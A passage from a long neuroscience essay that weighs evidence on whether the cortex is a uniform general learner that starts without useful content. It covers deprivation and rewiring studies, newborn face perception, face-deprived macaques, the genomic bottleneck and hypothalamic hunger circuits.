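Blindness from birth deprives human visual cortex of its usual input without surgery. Many blind people can distinguish raised dots 2.3 millimetres apart, and read Braille at an average of 7.5 characters a second. Brain imaging has found activity in their primary visual cortex while they read Braille or listen to complex sounds, and later studies linked activity there to language, arithmetic and memory. The language results matter most, because grammar and word meaning have little in common with the edges this area normally detects. Marina Bedny argued in 2017 that human cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could take on many unrelated functions.

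Activity in a brain area does not prove that the area contributes anything. Researchers can test this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disturbs the tissue beneath it. Cohen and colleagues reported in 1997 that blind readers made twice as many errors in Braille when the coil was over the back of the head as when it was aimed at the air. Amedi and colleagues found in 2004 that stimulation there also interfered with processing word meaning.

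Makin and Krakauer think these experiments are inconclusive. Repeated pulses affect connected areas as well as the one under the coil, so the errors might have come from elsewhere. Makin and Krakauer also find it suspicious that stimulating the back of the head disrupted Braille reading more than stimulating the part of the cortex that handles touch and movement in the reading hand. If visual cortex were only helping with touch, it should not contribute more than that area does. This second argument is weaker, because a reader might feel the dots well enough but fail to turn them into words, which would fit what Amedi and colleagues found.

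Makin and Krakauer's main objection is that most of the activity lies in higher visual areas, which were never purely visual. In sighted people, an area that processes visual motion also carries information about touch and sound. Sighted people who learned Braille by touch activated an area that normally responds to written words. An area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel a model of a hand. Across different categories of object, the patterns of activity that sounds produced in blind people resembled those that pictures produced in sighted people. In each case the area kept roughly its usual subject matter and received it through another sense.

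This is good evidence against the idea that blindness frees a large stretch of cortex for any use, but much weaker evidence against a general learner. The body area in a blind person still has most of its usual long-distance connections, and uniformity allows those to be innate. A general learner with those connections could easily come to do a similar job using a different source of information about bodies. A specialised body module that accepts information from any sense would produce the same result. Language in the primary visual cortex would be far harder to explain as a continuation of the area's normal work, but the human evidence for it is the least secure.

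Surgeons have restored sight to children as old as 12 by removing dense cataracts present from birth. The children could see something immediately and were susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Makin and Krakauer argue that restored sight would be useless if other functions had taken over the visual cortex. They acknowledge that some light may have got through the cataracts and trained the visual system. In response, they cite a study in which fish developed working visual circuits without neural activity. But fish have no neocortex, so that study can't show what human cortex does without input.

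### Losing an input and gaining one

Experiments on deaf cats allow a cleaner test than magnetic stimulation, because researchers can switch off a small area of cortex by cooling it. One team compared three cats that were born deaf with three that could hear. The deaf cats were better at locating lights far out to the side and at detecting motion, but no better at other visual tasks. Cooling an auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds removed their advantage in locating lights, and cooling another auditory area removed their advantage in detecting motion. In another experiment, on three cats deafened at eight days old, cooling a third sound-locating area almost eliminated responses to lights on the side opposite the cooled area. When the same area was cooled in hearing cats, they lost only their responses to sounds.

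So the auditory areas in deaf cats do take on visual work, but it is the same kind of work they do in hearing cats, which is finding where things are. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision. Makin and Krakauer take this as a sign that primary sensory cortex cannot change its function even when it is deprived of its usual input from birth.

The ferrets suggest a simpler explanation. Their rewired auditory cortex received a dense supply of fibres carrying visual signals, whereas deafness removes an input without bringing retinal fibres to the auditory thalamus. A general learner can't learn vision without visual data. Much of the evidence in this debate comes from animals and people who lost an input, and their cortex often changed less than enthusiasts had expected. Uniformity predicts what happens when an area gains a new and informative input early in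 life, which few experiments apart from the rewiring studies have provided. It makes no strong prediction about how much cortex changes after losing an input.

### Recovery after early brain damage

*How uniform is the neocortex?* cites a man who had his entire left hemisphere surgically removed when he was five. He had above-average intelligence, graduated from college and held a steady job. Since the left hemisphere usually handles most language processing, the post infers that his right hemisphere must have been able to take over the left's functions.

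That seems right, but it is weaker evidence for uniformity than it appears. The right hemisphere has areas in matching positions with similar connections, and brain scans of healthy people show that these areas are active during language tasks, though less strongly than those on the left. In children who had a left-hemisphere stroke around birth, language activity appears in the matching areas on the right. The same happened in a person born without a left temporal lobe. Children whose early stroke was on the right often have language difficulties too, so the right side evidently contributes from the start. In adults who lose language after a left-sided stroke, language activity also shifts to the right, but they recover much less well.

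The case for uniformity would be stronger if a child's language moved to motor cortex, but such a move does not usually happen. Most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities, which Makin and Krakauer take as evidence that healthy tissue cannot simply be reassigned. However, a large stroke also destroys the long-distance fibres that carry signals in and out, and no learner could recover a function without the connections it needs.

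### Makin and Krakauer's wider case

Researchers often cite changes in the brain's maps of the body as proof that cortex can take on a new function. After a monkey's middle finger is amputated, for example, the patch of cortex that used to respond to it begins to respond to the fingers on either side. Makin and Krakauer note that when scientists cut a nerve from the hand in related experiments, most of the change appeared immediately. New fibres could not have grown that quickly, so the neighbouring inputs must have been there already, hidden by the stronger input from the cut nerve.

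Part of the effect may come from the way researchers draw the maps. They usually assign each spot of cortex to the finger that produces the strongest response there, even if the spot responds to several fingers. One team scanned volunteers before and after numbing the index finger with an injection, and the neighbouring fingers seemed to take over its area. But when the team left the index finger out of the comparison, they saw the same apparent takeover in the scans from before the injection, when nothing in the brain had changed.

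The kitten experiments of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel raise the same issue. They sewed one of each kitten's eyes shut soon after birth and kept it closed for months. Afterwards, nearly all the cells they tested in visual cortex responded to the open eye. Most of those cells respond to both eyes in a normal cat, so the open eye's existing connections needed only to strengthen, although textbooks describe the change as a takeover.

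A larger jump seemed to occur in monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm. The hand area of their cortex came to respond to touch on the chin. Makin and Krakauer trace this change to the brainstem, because blocking the brainstem relay for the hand abolished the response, while blocking the face area of the cortex did not. The old map also persists. In a man who had lost a hand more than 30 years earlier, trying to move each missing finger still activated a separate patch of cortex.

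Makin and Krakauer argue that recovery and unusual skill arise when training strengthens existing connections and abilities. They begin with an experiment in mice, whose touch cortex has a separate cluster of cells, or barrel, for each whisker. After a stroke destroyed one barrel, no new cells in the neighbouring barrels began responding to its whisker. Some cells there had already responded to it weakly before the stroke, and their responses grew stronger only when the experimenters plucked all the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on that one.

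Monkeys with damage to the hand area of motor cortex fit this pattern. With intensive practice, they regained their dexterity in three to four weeks, and the remaining map of the hand expanded. In an earlier experiment, monkeys recovered without training in about two months, and the map of the fingers shrank. So expansion can't be what restores movement. In monkeys whose hand area was completely destroyed, the disability returned when premotor areas, which already had their own representation of the hand, were later damaged, but not when the rest of primary motor cortex was inactivated.

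The same reasoning applies to skills. Three people born without eyes had an unusually fine sense of touch, but detailed scans showed ordinary finger maps. In another study, sighted people caught up with blind people at recognising patterns by touch within four days of practice. The earlier string players began, the stronger their brain's response to touch on the left little finger (correlation 0.79). But people with a good sense of touch may be more likely to persist with an instrument, and early starters have usually practised for longer. Makin and Krakauer are equally sceptical of the claim that the brain absorbs tools into its map of the body. Professional litter pickers represented their gripper as less like a hand than novices did.

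Makin and Krakauer's argument convincingly corrects popular accounts of the endlessly adaptable brain, but it has a large gap when applied to how the cortex first acquires its functions. Many of the cases involve adults, and a general learner whose learning rate falls with age would also keep its old maps in adulthood. Makin and Krakauer nonetheless extend their conclusion to every stage of life, including early development.

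Transplants between rat embryos suggest that an area's identity is far from settled when the cortex begins to form. Sur describes how pieces of future visual cortex, moved to the area for touch, accepted fibres from the touch part of the thalamus and formed barrels. When experimenters moved tissue from the back of the cortex to the front on the twelfth day after conception, it sent fibres to the spinal cord, as its new neighbours did. Tissue moved on the fourteenth day sent fibres to the visual midbrain, as it would have done in its original position. These grafts show flexibility in wiring and structure, but not that the rat could use the tissue for a new purpose, so they would not meet Makin and Krakauer's three conditions either.

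### Could the cortex hold several innate programs?

The grafts can also be explained without a general learner. *How uniform is the neocortex?* compares this explanation to the way stem cells develop. Stem cells start out much alike and become different kinds of cell in different surroundings, but the genome contains the instructions for every kind. Similarly, each patch of cortex might contain several innate programs, and visual input might switch on the one for vision. In that case, the ferrets' auditory cortex ran a program that evolution had already supplied rather than learning how to process sight.

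The main ferret result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict orientation maps in rewired cortex. Both can also explain why sound-locating areas in deaf cats locate lights, and how the right hemisphere can take over language, since it might have its own language program. The ferrets' half-visual, half-auditory wiring is slightly easier to explain by gradual learning than by a switch, but a visual program running in unsuitable tissue might produce the same mixture.

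Results where input determines the details are more informative. Kittens raised seeing only stripes at certain angles devote more visual cortex to those angles. This could be described as an innate program with adjustable settings, but the more the settings depend on experience, the less the program explains. In cats whose eyes point in different directions, long connections in the visual cortex come to link cells that prefer the same eye, which doesn't happen in normal cats.

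Law and Constantine-Paton gave tadpoles a third eye, so that two eyes had to share one side of the optic tectum, the frog's main visual centre. The fibres from the two eyes sorted themselves into alternating stripes, much like those in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Frogs are unlikely to have evolved a program for a third eye. According to Sur, simple rules could produce such stripes by strengthening inputs that are active together and weakening those that are not. But the tectum is part of the midbrain, and nobody thinks it is a general learner like the cortex, so an elaborate map by itself is poor evidence of general learning.

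People also learn things that none of their ancestors did. Blind people can learn to read Braille, to perceive shapes through a device that stimulates the tongue, and to judge their surroundings from the echoes of clicks. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* treats the last two as strong support for a universal learner. But a supporter of innate programs can reply that echoes carry spatial information, which a program for spatial layout would process whichever sense it came through. This reply is reasonable, given the findings that cortical areas in blind people mostly handle the same kind of information as they do in sighted people.

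A decisive experiment would give young cortex an artificial input whose regularities are unlike those of any natural sense. If cells became tuned to those regularities and the animal could use them, a stored program could not explain the result. Until that experiment is done, a single learner is the simpler hypothesis, since it does not require every area to hold programs that most areas never use. It is only modestly simpler, because the rewiring experiments involve just two senses and a short list of programs could explain their results.

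The argument for innate motives doesn't need a uniform cortex, so it would still hold if the stored programs were only different ways of learning. But if the programs contain useful knowledge from the start, the cortex doesn't learn from scratch, and it might have some innate aims of its own.

### What deep learning adds

Transformers are artificial networks that now handle text, images and robot control with mostly the same design. Earlier computer vision often relied on parts designed specifically for vision. HMAX, a model of biological vision from the late 1990s, had built-in edge detectors and a fixed hierarchy of modules, and learned only a little. Networks that learn their own features from data have since outperformed it.

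A general learning method can handle more than perception. In the board game Go, it can also produce the judgements that human players call intuition. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Without the search, the network scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. That was close to the 3,144 scored by an earlier version of AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion five games to nil.

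*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* notes that many different learning algorithms, trained on natural sights or sounds, develop features like those in sensory cortex. It takes the comparison too far when it calls this a computational proof of the single-algorithm hypothesis. If anything, the observation weakens the case for a single algorithm, because when many algorithms lead to the same features, we can't tell from the features which algorithm produced them. We couldn't tell from cells' responses whether visual and auditory cortex use two different algorithms.

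The comparison's value as evidence also depends on how closely artificial networks resemble brains. Neuroscientists have not agreed on how the brain could implement anything like the standard method for training these networks. The success of deep learning makes it more plausible that the ferrets' auditory cortex learned to process sight, because it shows that such learning is possible. But it doesn't show that the cortex uses a single learning algorithm, since transformers would work just as well if the cortex ran a dozen unrelated ones.

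## Does the cortex start without useful content? Newborns, genes and early structure

The rewiring experiments did not rule out that the cortex holds useful programs before it has learned anything. If it learns from scratch, it holds none, and its first outputs help the animal no more often than random outputs would. Byrnes compares the cortex to an empty flash drive, a complex device that holds no useful data until someone writes to it.

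The idea that the cortex starts without useful content differs from the blank slate of popular debate, because the cortex's design is innate. Other parts of the brain can also supply innate behaviour from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

Learning from scratch is also much narrower than plasticity, which covers any lasting change in the brain. The mouse circuit that counts won fights is plastic, but it only keeps a tally. An artificial network may have millions of adjustable weights that mean nothing until it is trained. Byrnes suggests asking whether a bigger version would work better after training, which is probably true of the network but makes no sense for a tally.

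Some cases are harder to classify, such as the superior colliculus. It keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and corrects them when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this takes about eight adjustable numbers, but admits that he doesn't know the details. He accepts that there could be a grey area between counters and networks, and the colliculus may be closer to it than he supposes. Looking at the synapses won't settle such cases, because the same chemical mechanism can serve either a counter or a network.

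Birth is a convenient date for testing the hypothesis, but the definition doesn't depend on it. A fetus already hears sounds and moves its limbs, and its cortex could learn from both. By three months, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds. Useful behaviour in a young baby therefore counts against the hypothesis only if the cortex produced it and the baby did not learn it.

### Newborns and faces

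In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu reported that babies with a median age of nine minutes turned their heads and eyes further to follow a drawing of a face than to follow a scrambled one. Most psychologists ignored the result, partly because one-month-olds showed no such preference in other experiments. Gradual learning could hardly produce a preference that was present at birth, absent at one month and present again at two months.

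*CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) described experiments that reproduced both findings. In one, an experimenter who didn't know which picture was which slowly moved head-shaped pictures past 24 babies, who were 37 minutes old on average. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and a blank head through 21. In another, researchers timed how long older babies looked at still pictures. Five-week-olds had no preference and ten-week-olds preferred the face, but most 19-week-olds looked at the face least, perhaps because it had become boring.

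Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms. CONSPEC is an innate, rough specification of a face that makes a newborn turn towards anything that matches it. CONLERN learns what faces look like from whatever the baby attends to, and begins to influence looking at about two months. They placed CONSPEC below the cortex, in a system that probably includes the superior colliculus, and CONLERN mainly in the cortex. The pathway from the eye to the colliculus matures earlier than the one to the cortex. It also handles turning towards things at the edge of vision, which would explain why the early preference for faces appears when babies have to follow a picture but not when the picture stays in front of them.

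The innate specification of a face may be very crude. When Morton and Johnson's team tested 41 more newborns, the babies followed a detailed face only slightly further than three dark squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth, and the difference could have been chance (p = 0.064). Very fast learning is an unlikely explanation, since the preference did not grow with age over the first hours, and researchers have also observed it in human fetuses. But according to the 2015 review *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, newborns may not need any mechanism specific to faces. They may instead like patterns with certain general properties that faces have, such as a difference between the upper and lower halves.

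Chicks provide firmer evidence for two mechanisms because experimenters can damage their brains. Chicks raised in the dark prefer a stuffed hen to less natural objects, and they become attached to conspicuous objects they see early in life. Destroying a small region of the forebrain prevented the learned attachment but left the preference for the hen. That preference is broad too, since the head and neck of another species of similar size attract them just as well.

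Nobody can do this experiment on babies, so the location of CONSPEC is an inference. *Face Perception During Early Infancy*, which tested newborns, six-week-olds and 12-week-olds with one standard method, also concluded that the newborn preference is probably subcortical. But in *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019) found signs of cortical involvement. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old. Upright facelike patterns produced a clearly larger response than inverted ones, and the estimated source of that response partly overlapped the network that processes faces in adults.

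This is the best evidence in newborns against an empty cortex, but *Face detection mechanisms* points out that scalp recordings locate activity only approximately. Even if the location is right, the colliculus could be detecting the pattern and sending a signal to the cortex, which would then respond to faces without containing any description of a face.

### When the cortex gains control of movement

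Newborns can show what they know only by moving, even if they move just their eyes. Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, argue that the cortex does not yet control those movements. In rats, fibres from the primary motor cortex reach the spinal cord's motor neurons within days of birth. But on day 25, electrically stimulating the motor cortex still produces only the simplest movements, such as extending the wrist. On day 30, it produces more complex ones, such as grasping. In kittens under 60 days old, stimulation produced movement at 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67% by days 81 to 90. The midbrain can produce movements much sooner. Stimulating part of it, the superior colliculus, in a two-day-old kitten moves the eyes, limbs, neck, whiskers and ears.

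The human evidence is less direct. A stroke in an adult's cortex often causes immediate paralysis, whereas a similar stroke around birth causes no motor disability that can be detected at the time. The disability typically appears at least six months later, presumably when the cortex would have begun to control movement. Blumberg and Adolph also cite anatomical studies in which connections from the primary visual cortex to the next visual area appear only after four months. They estimate that cortical control of the eyes emerges between three and six months.

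Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) replied in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults* that the data fit a weak cortical influence at birth that gradually strengthens. They cite scans showing that in infants under six months, the major cortical networks are already organised much as in adults and become active during tasks. They add that adult thought depends on loops between the cortex and the regions below it, so a behaviour that relies on the midbrain may still involve thinking.

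Blumberg and Adolph (2023) added evidence from macaques in their answer, *Infant action and cognition*. In rats, cats and macaques, stimulating the motor cortex has no effect at first, then becomes increasingly effective from a similar stage of development. They now thought the human motor cortex was unlikely to influence movement before six months. But they had found no stimulation study of eye movements in any species, which is a serious gap because so many infant experiments measure looking. They also changed their account of human newborns. In the first paper, they reported that magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex elicits movements in newborns, but in the second they reported electrical activity in the arm muscles and no movement.

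Blumberg and Adolph have the better case on limbs, and the question of eyes remains open. But a late start doesn't prove that the cortex learns from scratch, because the cortex could contain an innate program that has no effect until its output fibres mature, just as the genes for adult teeth have their effect years after birth. Liu and colleagues' evidence isn't decisive either, because the learning-from-scratch hypothesis allows innate large-scale wiring. Emory University's *Earliest look at newborns' visual cortex* (2020) similarly reports that much of the scaffolding of visual cortex is in place in newborns, with weaker patterns of activity than in adults.

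### Do newborns imitate?

Many psychologists have believed that a newborn will stick out its tongue when an adult does. To do this, the baby would have to match the sight of the adult's tongue to its own tongue, which it has never seen. A 1988 study reported imitation in babies who had seen no face before the experimenter's. If the cortex were responsible, it would need to contain an innate link between sights and movements.

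Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, and some laboratories find the effect while others do not. Newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may do it when an adult does simply because the sight interests them. They also do it spontaneously, most often at birth and less over the next three months. Even genuine imitation would not show that the cortex was responsible. Blumberg and Adolph argue that newborns lack the necessary connections from visual to motor cortex, and that researchers should look to the superior colliculus instead.

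Learning in the womb complicates other experiments. Newborns with French mothers, lying face down on a small skateboard, moved their limbs more when they heard French than when they heard English. The researchers concluded that the cortex was ready to recognise the native language. But the babies could have become familiar with French before birth, and the brainstem also processes speech sounds. The researchers also failed to find the same effect in newborns whose mothers spoke English.

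### Animals and children without a cortex

The rest of an animal's brain can do a lot without the cortex. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker reviewed studies in which experimenters removed the cortex of rats soon after birth. As adults the rats could climb, swim, groom, play, eat and defend themselves. They could mate with normal partners, and the females could raise pups, though less competently than usual.

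Merker also described children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cortex is destroyed before birth and replaced by fluid. They are severely disabled, but many smile and laugh, cry when upset, and prefer certain people, toys or tunes. Some keep remnants of cortex, which makes their abilities harder to interpret than those of the rats.

These cases fit the view that an animal's first motives come from outside the cortex. The rats still wanted food, play and mates, and the children plainly liked some things and disliked others. The cases don't show that a normal cortex starts empty, because it might contain useful programs that these individuals lacked. The rats also kept their striatum, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning system, so some of their behavior may have been learned.

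### Monkeys that never saw a face

Humans and macaques have patches of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. These patches are in much the same places in every individual, which suggests innate content. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues scanned macaques from the age of one month to two years and found that the selectivity emerged during that time (*Development of the macaque face-patch system*, 2017). It could have emerged through either learning or slow maturation.

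To separate the two, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques that saw no faces (*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*). Staff wore welders' masks whenever they handled the monkeys, and played with them several times a day. The monkeys had toys and furry surrogates, and could hear and smell other monkeys. The researchers compared them with four normally raised macaques.

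By 200 days of age, all the normal monkeys had stable face patches. In the deprived monkeys, scans showed weak, inconsistent or no selectivity for faces anywhere. Yet these monkeys had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, so deprivation had not simply damaged their vision. Their hand patches were slightly larger than normal. When they viewed pictures freely, they looked more at hands than at faces, while the normal monkeys did the reverse.

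Arcaro and colleagues explain the consistent locations without an innate face template. From birth, the visual cortex contains maps in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the cortex that represents the centre of vision. This strengthens connections there, and a face patch forms. Scenes extend to the edges of vision, and scene patches form in cortex that represents the edges. People who learn to read also develop a patch for text in a consistent place, although reading is too recent for one to have evolved. A specialised area in a predictable location is therefore poor evidence of an innate module.

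The deprived monkeys could have been born with face patches that they then lost through disuse. Arcaro and colleagues object that nobody has found such patches at birth. In one-month-old macaques, the future face areas respond more to faces than to scenes, but respond as strongly to other objects as to faces. Arcaro and colleagues add that an innate patch that needs experience to survive would be hard to distinguish from a learned one. That is a fair objection, but visual cortex can lose early responses through disuse. The kittens with one eye sewn shut lost responses to that eye that normal kittens have from an early age.

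The study's conclusion that interest in faces is not innate is less secure, because the researchers first showed the deprived monkeys pictures of faces at 90 days. In human babies the newborn preference fades within a month or two, and a similar preference in monkeys could have faded before the test. Livingstone's group later supported Morton and Johnson's idea that subcortical processes drive early looking at faces, but rejected the idea of an actual face template. Yoichi Sugita had also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and some psychologists cite his earlier study as proof of an innate preference. Arcaro and colleagues point out that his deprived monkeys looked at faces more on average, but not significantly more.

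Human babies develop selective responses early. *Face detection mechanisms* cites a scanning study that found such responses in several cortical regions at two to nine months. *Rapid categorization of natural face images in the infant right hemisphere* tested 15 babies aged four to six months by showing them six pictures a second, with a face as every fifth picture. Electrodes over the right side of the head picked up a response 1.2 times a second, the rate at which faces appeared. By then, however, the babies had already seen many faces.

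Results from people born blind are harder for Arcaro and colleagues to explain. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports scans of blind volunteers as they explored 3D-printed faces and other objects by touch. The faces produced a selective response in the lateral fusiform gyrus, the same part of the cortex that responds to faces in sighted people. These volunteers can't have developed that selectivity by looking directly at faces.

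This shows that something other than vision can determine where a face area forms, most likely the area's innate connections to distant regions. It doesn't show that the area contained knowledge of faces before learning, since blind people can touch their own faces and other people's, and they know what a nose and a mouth are for. The deprived monkeys presumably touched their own faces too, but the experimenters tested them only with pictures. As with the body area in blind people, a general learner with suitable long-distance connections could explain both results. An innate module that accepts touch could too, but it would also have to deteriorate without the right experience.

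### Random wiring

Another of Byrnes's arguments for an empty start concerns tiny neurons called granule cells. The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. The hippocampus also has granule cells, as does layer 4 in many areas of the cortex. Many neuroscientists think these cells perform *pattern separation*, mixing incoming signals in many combinations so that similar inputs activate different sets of cells.

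Suppose x is a list of input signals and R is a fixed, random table of connections from the inputs to the granule cells. The activity h of the granule cells and the final output y are

h = f(Rx) and y = w·h

where f is a simple nonlinear function, such as a threshold, and w is a list of adjustable weights. Learning changes only w, by the rule

Δw = η(t − y)h

where t is the correct output and η sets the speed of learning. With enough granule cells, some will respond to a useful combination by luck, and learning can strengthen their connections and ignore the rest. Byrnes thinks evolution may have favoured this design because neurons can easily correct errors in one layer of connections, but would need something much more complicated to correct them through several.

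If R is random, it differs between individuals, so evolution can't pretrain the circuit by encoding useful weights w in the genome. Weights that detect a predator in one animal would detect nothing in its sibling. Even genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in the mushroom body, a learning centre with similar cells.

Byrnes's argument works well for the cerebellum but is much weaker for the cortex. The randomness is only local, because each granule cell mixes signals from nearby fibres, and in sensory cortex nearby fibres carry similar information. If all the weights from one small neighbourhood were equal, y would rise with the total activity there, almost regardless of the details of R. The genome could still build in a response to something coarse, such as movement on the left. The argument also covers only part of the cortex, since motor cortex has no distinct layer 4.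 The connections from layer 4 to the layers above it also seem fairly specific in adults, though learning might have made them so.

### The genomic bottleneck

Byrnes also doubts that the genome has room to specify the wiring. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. Suppose each of the 50 billion granule cells in the cerebellum connects to four out of 100 nearby fibres. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose the four, so recording one cell's choice takes about 22 bits. Recording the choices for all the cells would take about 1.1 trillion bits, roughly 180 times the capacity of the genome.

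The neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar calculation for the whole brain in his 2019 paper on learning and innateness. With 10¹¹ neurons and about 1,000 synapses each, the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37), so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that evolution must have found compact rules for building useful circuits, because many animals can do so much soon after birth. A rule such as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" can specify billions of connections in a few words. So the genome is too small to list arbitrary connections one by one, but it could still encode innate knowledge that compresses well. A face template made of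 three dark patches, for example, would take up very little of the genome.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Koulakov, Zador and colleagues gave every neuron in a large artificial network a label. A much smaller network, which stood for the genome, used the labels of any two neurons to calculate the strength of the connection between them. Training adjusted the small network until the large one it generated performed well. Storing the small network took orders of magnitude less information than listing all the large network's weights, but in some cases the large network performed almost as well before any training of its own as a fully trained network.

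Evolutionary pretraining is therefore possible in principle, and the size of the genome doesn't rule it out. But the model doesn't show where in the brain evolution used it. Byrnes's complaint about the 2019 paper, that innate circuits in the brainstem could account for much of what newborn animals do, applies here too. The method also needs informative labels, and the cell atlases found far fewer distinct cell types in the cortex than in the hypothalamus and brainstem. But a cell's position along a chemical gradient could serve as a label, which would favour innate maps over innate concepts.

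### Core knowledge and evolved modules

Other researchers think the mind starts with much richer content. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes that infants have innate systems of *core knowledge* about a few subjects, including objects, agents, number and space. Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker go further and argue that the mind has many evolved modules for particular problems. If either view is right and these systems are in the cortex, the cortex does not learn from scratch.

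One of the strongest experiments for core knowledge tested newborns on number. They listened to sequences in which each syllable was repeated either 4 or 12 times, then saw displays of 4 or 12 objects. They looked longer at the display whose number matched what they had heard. In three-month-olds, changing the number of objects on display activates the parietal region that adults use for number.

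Blumberg and Adolph reply that the parietal cortex can't yet direct a baby's eyes, so its activity probably reflects signals from the lower structures that do. If they're right, the cortex might still start empty. But then either circuits below the cortex can match numbers across hearing and sight in newborns, which would be surprising for the midbrain, or the looking measure is unreliable.

The evidence for innate morality is weaker. In a well-known 2007 experiment, infants aged six and ten months watched a shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it back, and afterwards the infants reached more often for the helper. A later study reported a similar preference in the gaze of three-month-olds, and its supporters spoke of an "innate moral core". But when Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated the experiment with older infants across 37 laboratories (2024),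 about 49% chose the helper, no better than chance.

Evolved-module theorists can point out that people everywhere develop similar abilities in roughly the same order, often with little teaching. A general learner could produce the same pattern if all children had similar bodies, similar surroundings and the same innate signals directing their attention. Both sides agree that evolution built in a lot of specific content, but they disagree about whether any of it is in the cortex. Experiments that measure only behaviour can't settle that disagreement.

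### Activity before experience

The most difficult cases come from before birth, or before the eyes open. When experimenters keep a young animal's eyelids closed and then record from its visual cortex, they find that many cells already respond most strongly to edges at particular angles, so the cortex has useful structure before the animal has seen anything.

The visual cortex receives input even before the eyes open, from waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina and travel on to the brain. Blocking these waves severely disrupts the development of visual cortex. Mice with a mutation that makes the waves less orderly have abnormal visual responses and fail to track moving stripes. Byrnes suggests that the waves may serve as artificial training data. Ge and colleagues reported in 2021 that the waves in mice tend to move in the direction that the scene will move when the animal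 runs forward.

The motor system has something similar. A week-old rat's brainstem produces hundreds of thousands of brief twitches a day during sleep, and each one sends a burst of sensory feedback to the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph think this feedback helps form a map of the body in motor cortex, weeks before the area can control movement. If they are right, genes can give rise to the map by making the limbs twitch, without specifying it directly in the cortex.

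A cortex trained in this way would have useful content at birth, even though it had learned from scratch. Whether to call that content innate is largely a matter of terminology, since the genome set up both the cortex and the signals that trained it. But those signals come from the retina and the brainstem, which fits Byrnes's division of the brain quite well.

Neurons can fire in an ordered way without any sensory experience. In *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids* (2025), Tjitse van der Molen, Tal Sharf and colleagues recorded recurring firing sequences in organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, which had never had a body or senses. Slices of newborn mouse cortex produced similar sequences, but cortical cells that had been separated and then reconnected in a dish did not, so the order seems to depend on how the tissue assembles itself.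 Refuting learning from scratch would require evidence that such a sequence already helps an animal do something, which organoids can't provide because they have no behavior.

Even if the cortex did start with some useful content, the argument for innate motives could still hold. An innate preference for edges at certain angles would help an animal to see, and an innate face template would help it to find faces, but neither would make it want anything. It would still need a reason to look at faces rather than away from them. An innate cortical module that treated some outcomes as better than others would give the cortex a motive of its own, but none of the experiments on newborns, deprived monkeys or early brain activity has found one.

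## What the drive circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem do

Experimenters have found small groups of cells outside the cortex that make an animal want something. Most of these findings depend on optogenetics, in which researchers give one type of neuron a light-sensitive protein and then switch those neurons on or off through an optical fibre while the animal moves about. Chemogenetics does this more slowly, with an artificial receptor and a drug. With both methods, only cells that use a chosen gene respond, so a researcher can control a few hundred neurons in the hypothalamus without affecting their neighbours, whereas an ordinary electrode excites everything near its tip.

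Researchers test whether a circuit motivates an animal as well as making it move by switching on the circuit's neurons. They check whether the animal prefers or avoids the place where this happens, or whether it will work for something it would otherwise ignore.

### Hunger

AgRP neurons lie in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus, and are named after agouti-related protein, one of the chemicals they release. They respond to signs of the body's energy supply, such as leptin (a hormone from fat), ghrelin (a hormone from the stomach) and low glucose. Fasting makes them more active. They mostly inhibit other cells, both in the hypothalamus and further away.

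*AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that using light to switch on only 800 AGRP neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes, without practice. The mice ate more when the light controlled more neurons, flashed faster or stayed on longer. The stimulation made them eat rather than drink. According to *Researchers Discover How Hunger Boosts Learning About Food in Mice* (2021), from the Boston hospital BIDMC, a recently fed mouse eats as if it had gone without food for days when these neurons are switched on. Switching on the neighbouring POMC neurons makes mice eat less and lose weight.

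When researchers first recorded from AgRP neurons in freely moving mice, the neurons' activity fell within seconds of a hungry mouse seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite. Hormone levels can't change that fast, so other neurons must carry the signal. The result was puzzling because neurons whose activity falls before a meal would seem unable to drive eating.

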